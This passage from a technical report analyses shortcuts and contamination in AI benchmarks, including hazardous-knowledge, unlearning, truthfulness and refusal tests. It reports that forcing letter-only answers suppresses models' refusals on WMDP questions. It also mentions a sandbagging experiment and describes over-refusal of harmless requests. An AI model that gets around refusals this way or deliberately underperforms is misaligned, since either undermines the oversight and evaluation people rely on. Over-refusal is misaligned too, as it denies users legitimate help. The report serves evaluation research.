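But Land and Bikel don't conclude that the keys leaked. Skywork trained the model on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which could have included benchmark items by accident. The developers might also have created training data to suit the benchmarks, or picked the version that scored best on them. Land and Bikel call this over-optimisation, and no one can tell it apart from contamination using the models' answers alone. Skywork hasn't released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel couldn't check whether it overlaps with the benchmarks.

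A model that has not seen the items can also learn the habits that produced the wrong keys. RM-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, sometimes pairs a short response marked as correct with a longer one containing a deliberate error. The error may matter less to a reader than the detail missing from the short response. A model that learned from similar data to prefer the response without the error would agree with the key for the wrong reason, by using what this report calls an artifact.

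A further test could separate the wrong keys that follow such a rule from those that look like isolated slips. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test could help by training a model on most of the benchmark and checking which wrong keys it predicts in the rest. If Skywork's model agreed mainly with the predictable wrong keys, it might have learned the rule. If it agreed just as often with the isolated slips, a leak would be much more likely.

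Land and Bikel also estimated each model's ability separately on each group of items. Their estimates show how much a model's ability can differ between groups for reasons other than knowing the questions. Reward models did better than their own average on judging responses and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units, which fits what their developers trained them to do.

Such specialisation can cause false alarms in the signed likelihood-ratio test when the suspect and secure items cover different subjects. With 20 items like those in the earlier example in each set, a gap of 0.3 gives an L of about 0.5, which is too small to notice. With 1,000 in each set, the same gap gives an L of about 3.4. Exams rarely have enough items for this to matter, but many benchmarks do. Investigators should therefore match the two sets by subject and consider the size of the gap as well as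 its statistical significance.

### Detectors that use a model's probabilities

Unlike exam candidates, language models assign a probability to every possible next word, and they tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. An investigator with access to these probabilities can use them to look for contamination without comparing right and wrong answers.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki et al., 2026) tested three such detectors on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference compares suspect text with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses synthetic comparison text. CoDeC measures how the model's confidence changes when it is shown other examples from the same dataset first. Overall, the detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

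Even 60% can be a poor result when the model was not trained on most of the text. Zarzecki and colleagues tested detectors on three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. Its developers had trained it on the training questions of the maths benchmark GSM8K, but not on its test questions or on either part of MMLU or of DROP, a reading benchmark. A detector that always answered "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in nine.

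LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks for every model size, though only GSM8K's had been in the training data. It uses a benchmark's test questions as the unseen comparison text, so it was probably detecting differences in style or difficulty between the training and test questions. The signed likelihood-ratio test has the same weakness when the secure items differ in subject from the suspect ones.

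On seven medical models, LLM Dataset Inference correctly labeled all 14 sets of test questions as unseen but detected only four of the 14 sets the models had trained on. CoDeC classified 11 of the 28 sets correctly, fewer than the 14 a detector would get right by labeling every set as unseen. On average, CoDeC could distinguish broad sources of training data from unseen benchmarks, but it could not distinguish a benchmark's training questions from its test questions.

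Post-Hoc Dataset Inference mainly needed more text. When it had samples about the size of a benchmark, its artificial text was easy to tell from real text, and it was right in 12 of 32 cases. That rose to 23 of 32 when its generator was trained on nearly all of the much larger original datasets. Zarzecki and colleagues used the detectors' default settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve some of these results.

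They also tried two of the detectors on models whose developers haven't fully disclosed the training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family tested on GSM8K's training questions except Google's Gemma 3, so they infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. This is weak evidence, because the same detector missed 10 of the 14 training sets for the medical models.

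*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) divides failures of contamination detection into two kinds. In the first, the comparison text is unsuitable, so a difference doesn't indicate whether the model was exposed. In the second, the comparison is sound but the sample is too small to detect the exposure. Larger samples help only with the second kind. When the comparison text is unsuitable, they increase the detector's confidence in a wrong answer.

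The 60% success rate doesn't show that probability-based detectors are worse than methods based on answer patterns, because the studies tested different things. Zarzecki and colleagues knew what many of their models had trained on. Land and Bikel measured how well they could find wrong answer keys, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well they could detect a prompted change in behaviour. Open models such as OLMo 2 would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could apply person fit and the signed likelihood-ratio test to GSM8K questions that OLMo 2 did and did not train on, and estimate each question's difficulty from models that had seen neither set.

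## How much of a safety benchmark's score can be earned without the intended evidence?

Many safety benchmarks use the same question formats as the benchmarks discussed so far, so they can have the same shortcuts. One of the most widely used is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 3,668 four-option questions on biology (1,273), chemistry (408) and cybersecurity (1,987). They test knowledge that is related to weapons but meant to be harmless in itself, and developers treat a high score as a sign that a model may also know dangerous things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, includes WMDP chemistry scores of 59% to 78% in its assessment of weapons risks. It adds that the benchmark does not test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

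In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models could answer the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP-Bio from the options alone. The models got 50%, 51% and 55% right, and all three were right on 405 questions (32%). If they had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions (1 in 64). Even at their actual success rates, independent answers would have produced only about 180 such questions. The models therefore tended to succeed on the same questions, which suggests that the options contain clues to the answer.

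Memorization is an unlikely explanation because the best-performing model, Llama 3.3 (70B), has a reported training cut-off of December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

One cue is the length of the options. Always picking the longest one gets 46% right, with no knowledge of biology. But it can be hard to tell whether a model used length or knowledge to answer a question. For example, one of the 405 questions asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses. The correct answer is both the longest option and the only one that matches what a textbook says about influenza.

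O'Brien and colleagues call the other 868 questions the robust subset. They used it to evaluate three 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and two on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology.

| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
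| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Leaving out the shortcut questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points. But the table suggests that "shortcut" is too strong a word for many of these questions. Filtering out biology documents should not affect a model's ability to spot the longest option, yet the stronger filter lowered the score on the shortcut questions from 73% to 49%. Much of the unfiltered model's success on these questions probably came from knowing some biology, as with the question about renewable resources.

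A model that got all 405 shortcut questions right and guessed on the rest would answer 405 + 217 = 622 correctly, or 49%. This estimate is not an upper limit, because each of the three models scored slightly higher without seeing the questions. A score of around 50% on WMDP-Bio is therefore weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

Shortcuts alone cannot explain the much higher scores of stronger models. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and Code World Model (CWM), a coding model from Meta, scored 78.1%. Even if both models got every shortcut question right, Maverick must also have got at least 80% of the robust questions right, and CWM at least 68%.

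O'Brien and colleagues also tested their models without listing the answer options, using the 1,076 questions that make sense without them. They calculated the probability a model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The filtered models did no better than chance, although they had scored 34–35% on the robust multiple-choice questions. The robust subset may therefore still contain some cues. But the format without listed options is also harder, so a model with a little knowledge could fall to chance for that reason alone.

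WMDP tests only facts, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological misuse may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images. Biosecurity benchmarks that include images need their own partial-input tests, because they could have the same weakness as MicroVQA and the other image benchmarks.

### When the model has to answer with a letter

A model that can pick the right option may still refuse to explain the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave every WMDP question to two small chat models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen3 (8B), in two forms. The first was the usual multiple-choice question, with an instruction to output only a letter. The second had no options and asked for an answer in words, and each model answered it eight or ten times.

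When the models had to answer in words, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When they had to choose a letter instead, both almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused to answer in words. Accuracy did not drop noticeably on those questions either.

The instruction to give only a letter matters more than the options. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When they showed it the options without a format instruction, its reply had a probability of about 0.5 of starting like a refusal. Telling it to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

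They think choosing a letter and refusing compete inside the model. Llama's choice of letter formed within a few middle layers, while its refusals of open-ended questions built up gradually over many layers. They also measured how closely the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with refusal. For questions that Llama usually refused, the match was about 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions.

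In a causal test, switching off the ten attention heads (small components of the network) that contributed most to choosing a letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads made little difference. This supports the paper's explanation, but switching off these heads restored only a small part of the refusals that the instruction had suppressed, and the same test did not work on Qwen.

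It may also be reasonable to treat the two forms differently, since the letter B is much less useful to an attacker than a paragraph of explanation. WMDP accuracy does not show whether a model would give hazardous information to someone who asked for it. If people can use a model only through its developer's website and its refusals work well, the score may overstate the risk. Users can train the refusals out of a model with public weights, so the hazardous information it has learned matters more.

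### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Researchers also use WMDP to evaluate unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. A model can still use the shortcuts after it has lost the knowledge, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which low accuracy indicates successful unlearning and high accuracy suggests failure.

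If someone removed all knowledge of hazardous biology from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, it would still score 46% by always picking the longest option. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, and chance is 25%. Measured from chance, the altered model would therefore appear to have kept (46 − 25) / (52.8 − 25) = 76% of the knowledge that had been removed.

The filtered models scored below 46%, so they can't have been following this rule consistently. The shortcut questions still made the filtering look less complete. The model with the weaker filter scored 16 points above chance on the whole benchmark but only 9 points above it on the robust questions. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models was still visible on the shortcut questions, where the filters lowered scores by 17 and 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the robust ones. Comparing a model with an unfiltered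 version is therefore more informative than checking whether its score has fallen to 25%.

A failed experiment also hints that models were using cues. O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite scientific documents about hazardous biology to contain false information, then trained models on the rewritten documents. They hoped to worsen the models' knowledge, but the training often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions. The documents may also have kept some true statements.

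The evidence on the cybersecurity questions is thinner. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) removed facts from a model, then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether its accuracy would recover. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they examined. The correct answer was the longest option on 11 of those 21, but on only one of the other seven. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

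Some cues are in the question rather than the options. One item that Sondej and Yang found asks what the "max_len" setting of a software-testing program does, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. A choices-only test could miss this cue.

Other questions stay answerable because unlearning was never likely to affect them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The study's model started with 58% accuracy. If it keeps that accuracy on the harmless questions and falls to chance (25%) on the others, its score will be (20 × 0.58 + 108 × 0.25) / 128 = 0.30. A tester who expects 25% would conclude that some hazardous knowledge was left.

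Researchers often use the documents that come with WMDP for unlearning. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched these documents for keywords from the correct answers and found matches for 93% of the biology questions but only 46% of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of the cybersecurity matches, and only one contained anything relevant to the question. They estimate that the documents cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but even the keyword count suggests that a model could unlearn all the documents and still answer many of the questions.

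One way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question with the options in different orders. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that Google's Gemma (2B) answered 44.0% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly in the usual order but only 13.5% correctly in all 24 possible orders. Requiring a correct answer in every order rules out nearly all lucky guesses, but a model can still use the length cue, because the longest option is the longest in any order.

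A low score after unlearning can also be misleading. Farrell and colleagues' model answered A to 62% of the questions after one common unlearning method, compared with 25% before. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12% of the time, and two versions, each trained with a different unlearning method, chose it 63% and 94% of the time. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge from these models or trained them to avoid the topic. O'Brien and colleagues found that one method for suppressing hazardous knowledge quickly stopped working when they trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

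### TruthfulQA and its revision

A high score on a truthfulness test suggests that a model is safer, so a shortcut that raises the score makes the model look safer than it is. The best-known truthfulness test is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans intended models to answer in their own words, but they also made a multiple-choice version.

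Many of the wrong options in that version were paraphrases of each other, because its makers had written them as reference answers for grading free-form replies. This did little harm at first, because the original procedure calculated the probability of each answer separately and the model never saw the options together. Testers later began showing the model all the options at once, which made a new kind of shortcut possible.

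Take an invented set of options:

> A. Astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China.
>
> B. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.
>
> C. You can make out the Great Wall from the Moon.
>
> D. No single building or wall on Earth is visible to the naked eye from the Moon.

If three of a multiple-choice question's four options mean the same thing and only one option is right, the fourth must be the answer, whatever the question is. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that rules like this could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA with the questions hidden, compared with about 22% for random guessing. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the rules scored about 67%.

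TruthfulQA's makers responded in January 2025 with a version that has one right and one wrong answer to each question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They kept the two answers similar in length and format where they could. They also argued that most earlier results were probably still valid, because nearly all models did better on the new version. If models had been using the extra options to narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better on the old one.

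This argument leaves out the difference in chance rates. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 75% on the new two-option version and about 61% on the old one. Cues in the old version could therefore raise the model's score there by as much as 14 points without lifting it above its score on the new version. The makers also describe models' scores on the two versions as very similar. For a model that doesn't know most of the answers, similar scores would suggest that the old version's extra options were helping it.

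The new version can still be partly answered without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained the small model they had used on MMLU-Pro to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it got 83% right. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.66.

Part of this success may be legitimate, because many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements that can be judged without the question. A model that rejects the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, for example, is using the knowledge it is supposed to use. This may explain why BenchMarker flagged so few of the TruthfulQA questions that models solved from the options alone. But a model that recognises a true statement might not tell the truth to a user who believes the opposite, so the multiple-choice format may miss part of what the benchmark is meant to measure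 even when a model uses no shortcut.

### Six features that ignore the meaning

To find out how much the wording alone gives away, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It sees only six features of an answer:

- the number of negations
- whether it opens with a negation
- the proportion of hedging words
- the number of words
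- their average length
- how varied the vocabulary is

The classifier was trained on four fifths of the 790 answer pairs in the new TruthfulQA and tested on the rest, and this was repeated until every pair had been tested. It correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% by chance.

They also report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 means the features don't help, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. The AUC for TruthfulQA was 0.715.

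Namjoo and colleagues point out that 68.9% is higher than the top score of 66.9% on one public leaderboard. But the top model on that leaderboard had only 8 billion parameters, so the strongest models were probably missing from it.

Negation is the most important cue. The classifier's accuracy falls to 62.5% when it can't use the number of negations. The project's web page, *Judging by the Cover*, reports that 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones begin with a negation.

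A truthful answer to a question about a misconception often begins with "No", as Namjoo and colleagues accept. This is a good defence of any single question, but not of the benchmark as a whole. Outside TruthfulQA, people also ask surprising questions to which the answer is yes, and a model that leans towards "No" will get those wrong. A benchmark can test for this habit only if it includes enough questions of this kind.

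Namjoo and colleagues tested the effect of reversing the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and used negation and hedging, while the true answer was a short, direct statement. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. For comparison, they told the model to write another 131 pairs naturally, without shaping the answers for or against these features.

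They then trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine language models, and tested the classifiers on both sets. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 (3B) was right on 63% of the ordinary pairs but only 27% of the reversed ones. Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% on the reversed pairs. The six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong.

Some of these classifiers had clearly learned the cues, because one that relied only on knowledge would not score far below 50%. But they had trained on TruthfulQA's answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn the cues from the benchmark without measuring how much an ordinary chatbot uses them when it takes the test.

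Choosing questions with item response theory (IRT) does not solve the problem either. Researchers had used IRT to pick about 100 TruthfulQA questions that could stand in for the full set. On the 95 that Namjoo and colleagues could use, the six features had an AUC of 0.702, almost the same as on the whole benchmark.

### Long answers in hallucination tests

The same six features do far better on HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from hallucinated ones, which contain made-up content. Namjoo and colleagues found that the features reach an AUC of 0.973. They do so well because the hallucinated answers, which a language model wrote, average 11.2 words, while the accurate ones average 2.3.

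TurnTrout had already warned against using HaluEval. A rule that calls every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 62.6% of the time, so it made little use of answer length. A model trained on HaluEval would be much more likely to learn this cue. Used as a hallucination detector, that model might score very well on the benchmark but reject careful, detailed answers in real use.

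Flaws like this can spread when researchers reuse old questions. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the six features had an AUC of 0.971, even though they don't use the question or the document that the answer was supposed to be based on. A developer who tested a detector on both benchmarks might mistake the second result for independent confirmation of the first.

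MedHallu, a medical hallucination benchmark, had an AUC of 0.821. Length explains only part of this, since word count alone gives 0.710. PIQA, the benchmark of everyday physical tasks, was at the low end with 0.509, yet BenchMarker flagged a fifth of its questions as having shortcuts. A low AUC is therefore good evidence about these six features, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

### Which way the score is wrong

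The same flaw can make a model look more dangerous in one test and safer in another:

| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Effect of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | The model may know dangerous things | They overstate the danger |
| Unlearning | The model still has the knowledge | They hide successful removal |
| Truthfulness | The model gives true answers | They overstate safety |
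| Hallucination detection | The model can spot made-up content | They overstate reliability |

Overstating danger is the safer mistake when a developer compares a model's score with a fixed limit, because it leads the developer to add safeguards that the model does not need. It may not be safer when the developer compares the model with others, because shortcuts can make models look more alike than they are.

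*Code World Model Preparedness Report* makes such a comparison when it describes CWM's WMDP scores as on par with or below those of similar open models. On the biology questions, CWM scores 8.3 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick. If both models got all 405 shortcut questions right, the whole gap would come from the other 868 questions, and CWM would be about 12 points behind on those. Because CWM has the lower score, understating the gap does not make it look safer than it is. But if a new model were 12 points ahead of existing models on the 868 robust questions, its lead on the full benchmark could be only eight points, and the model's developer might wrongly conclude that it added little risk.

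### Refusal tests and the habit of saying no

In a refusal benchmark such as HarmBench, the intended evidence is the request, particularly what someone could do with the answer. A model can earn the same points by reacting to alarming words. Since HarmBench contains only harmful requests, a model that refused all requests, even harmless ones, would also get a perfect score.

Such a habit can easily earn points. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' sandbagging experiment, telling models to be as cautious as possible raised their estimated ability on HarmBench, although nothing in the instruction helped them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A truthfulness score probably wouldn't reveal the habit, because it was almost unrelated to how strict models were about refusing.

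An ordinary partial-input test does not work well on a safety benchmark, because without the request there is nothing to refuse. A tester can instead keep the alarming words but change the request's purpose so that the model should help, as in "How do I kill a process that has frozen on my server?" Refusing such requests is called over-refusal.

Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with similar vocabulary, and gets these results from two models:

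| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Second | 98 | 60 | 38 |

A benchmark with only the harmful requests would rank the second model higher. But that model also refuses 60 of the harmless requests, so much of its score may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Subtracting the refusals of harmless requests is similar to subtracting the chance rate from a multiple-choice score. The correction is rough, because some requests are hard to classify and a cautious model may be right to refuse a few that the tester considered harmless.

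The tester can also rewrite harmful requests in bland language. The model should still refuse them, but it will tend to answer if its refusals depend on alarming words rather than on what the answer could be used for.

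## What should be done with flagged questions?

A flag shows that an item's results were unexpected, but it does not prove a leak or any other fault, so someone has to read the item before deciding what to do. The team can correct a wrong answer key or rewrite an option that stands out, but it has to replace a leaked item. An item that models solve by legitimate inference may not need any change.

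### How often reviewers confirm a flag

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, measured how often a flagged item turns out to be faulty. They start from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If one ability really does explain the scores, models that do well overall should also do better on each item, and success on any item should go with success on any other. They use three statistics, all of which should be positive for a sound item:

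- The item–total correlation compares results on the item with total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with every other item. It treats each right answer as a hidden continuous score passing a threshold, and estimates how closely the hidden scores for two items are related.
- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

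Suppose 80 models answer two items. Twenty get both right, 10 get both wrong, 25 get only the first right and 25 get only the second right. The correlation between the items has the same sign as 20 × 10 − 25 × 25 = −425, so it is negative, and models that get one item right tend to get the other wrong. An item that correlates negatively with many others is probably flawed.

Truong and colleagues used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical items, a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment reviewed the maths items, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam. One of the original authors checked AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The reviewers looked for ambiguous wording, wrong keys and grading faults. They confirmed 42 of the 50 flags (84%) on the benchmark with the highest precision.

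In one maths item, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question wrote prices with two decimals. An AIR-Bench item used slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether the model would produce a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

The 84% is the best of nine results and should be compared with the share of faulty questions in a random sample. About 30% of the first 100 questions in the maths benchmark GSM8K were faulty, nearly all because of the grader, so random picks would also have found a fair number of faults there. The faults still matter, because DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after an earlier team revised GSM8K, according to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work.

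This method can't reliably identify leaked questions, because a leaked question can still correlate positively with the rest, and a sound one can correlate negatively because it needs a different ability. The method also needs many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, which is more than most small teams have.

### Removing questions

Deleting flagged questions is the simplest fix, but any deletion changes scores and can reorder models that were close together. A team can delete the same number of questions at random, many times, and compare the results to see how much of the change is due to which questions were removed rather than how many.

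Brown and colleagues used this control when they pruned VSI-Bench, the benchmark about videos of rooms. Their automatic method, Iterative Bias Pruning, scores every item by how well a model can predict its answer without the video, removes the highest-scoring batch, and rescores the rest. Rescoring is necessary because deletions create new patterns. For example, if a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is 2, 3 may become the best guess.

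They also wrote filters by hand for each type of question, which removed, for instance, questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The result, VSI-Bench-Debiased, has 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions. The table shows the gap between scores with and without the video for a version of LLaVA-Video-7B trained on similar questions.

| Method of removal | Questions removed | Gap in points |
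|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random | 54% | 12.2–12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning across question types | 19.5% | 12.4 |

The filters lowered the score without video from 44.7% to 32.0% and the score with video from 57.1% to 48.7%, which widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap unchanged, so the widening comes from the choice of questions. But the filters widened the gap by more than about two points for only two of the seven models tested, the two that had scored highest without video. This is plausible because a model that never learned the patterns has a score that changes little when they are removed. As a further check, Brown and colleagues pruned MMMU, where they had found few learnable patterns, and the result was within the range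 of random removal.

Pruning also changed what VSI-Bench measures. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so easy questions rose from 22% to 55% of the direction questions. Brown and colleagues recommend using the pruned set alongside the original. They have not rerun their stress test on the pruned set.

Which questions are removed also depends on the detector. When a language model and a simpler statistical model each selected 200 VSI-Bench questions to remove, Brown and colleagues reported an overlap that works out to about 19 questions, compared with about eight expected by chance. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

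### Pruning TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of true and false answers. Their method, Audit-Prune, looks for pairs that reinforce the cues their six-feature classifier uses, such as more negation in the true answer. It removes the worst pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC over the limit.

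With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 and the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Random subsets of the same size still had an AUC of 0.715. AFLite, an older method that removes the items a set of classifiers can predict most easily from the text, reduced the AUC to 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because success is measured with the same six features that Audit-Prune is designed to neutralise.

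A better test is whether classifiers trained on the pruned set rely less on the cues. On the new pairs with reversed cues, the classifier based on Llama 3.2 (3B) was right 45% of the time after training on the pruned set, 27% after training on the full set, and 24% after training on random subsets. Pruning helped, but 45% is still below chance, so some misleading cues probably remain.

The ranking of 14 models on the pruned set correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. Random subsets averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so there is little sign that pruning disturbed the ranking more than removing questions at random would. But pruning cannot undo a leak, because all 476 pairs come from the public benchmark. It also removes some questions to which "No" is simply the natural answer.

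### Deleting what today's models can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a harsher rule, B-Clean. They run every model they want to compare without the images, delete each question that any of them gets right, and then test the models on the remaining questions with the images included. The table shows accuracy before and after the deletions.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
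|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues take the lower scores and two changes in ranking as signs that answers found without images had inflated the original results. But B-Clean also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, it would remove about half the questions in a sound benchmark.

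The questions that survive the filter are also unusual. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. One likely reason is that the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, since every model fails those without the image. It also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because good models are marked wrong on those with or without the image. Deleting every question that models can answer without the image may therefore raise the share of faulty questions in a benchmark.

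Removing questions at random as a control would help to interpret the rankings, but Asadi and colleagues do not report doing this. Both ranking changes were swaps between second and third place. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models started only 0.4 points apart, so removing random questions could easily have reversed their order. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to about one point behind. Chance is unlikely to explain a shift that large, although the final difference is only about five questions.

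Filtering by particular models also makes comparisons with other models unfair. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that a chosen set of models failed. Suppose two models can each solve half of 1,000 questions, independently of each other. If the organisers keep only the 500 that the first model fails, the first will score 0% and the second about 50%. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and advise using B-Clean only to compare the models used for the filtering.

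### Rewriting questions

Rewriting a flagged question keeps subject matter that deletion would lose, but each new version needs checking. Namjoo and colleagues chose to delete pairs partly because rewritten answers would have to be checked again for whether they were true or false.

Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to compare repaired benchmarks with the originals. In GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model, which made the test harder as intended. But the share of items with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how much an atomic number changes,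 and the key is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong.

The added options may be no worse than the old ones. MMLU-Pro items have up to nine wrong options, compared with three in MMLU, so they are more likely to be faulty even if each option is equally likely to be implausible. If faults were independent, these figures would imply that about 2% of the wrong options in each version are implausible.

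Asking a language model to fix the faults doesn't work well either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA items and a list of each item's writing errors. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new error. These percentages are rough because BenchMarker's judges also make mistakes. A team that rewrites an item should repeat the original checks on the new version.

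### Taking away the options

A model can't use cues in answer options it never sees. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the answer key. Comparing an answer with the key is easier than judging whether it is correct without the key.

They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check free-form answers. They used Scott's π to measure agreement with the program's grades, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple-choice results scored 0.26. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the answer key and 0.98 with it.

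The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because the matcher and the program grade the same answer, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt. An unsure model would often give different answers on separate attempts. But in 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option after failing to produce the answer itself, and random variation would not produce such an uneven split.

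On the knowledge benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% when the options were removed, and several models changed rank. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

Answer matching has practical limits. Many questions make no sense without their options, or have several correct answers. Removing these cut the two benchmarks by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. When questions about hazardous knowledge are open-ended, models start refusing again, and a grader must not count a refusal as ignorance. Answer matching also doesn't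 fix questions whose answers have leaked or that a model can answer without reading the passage.

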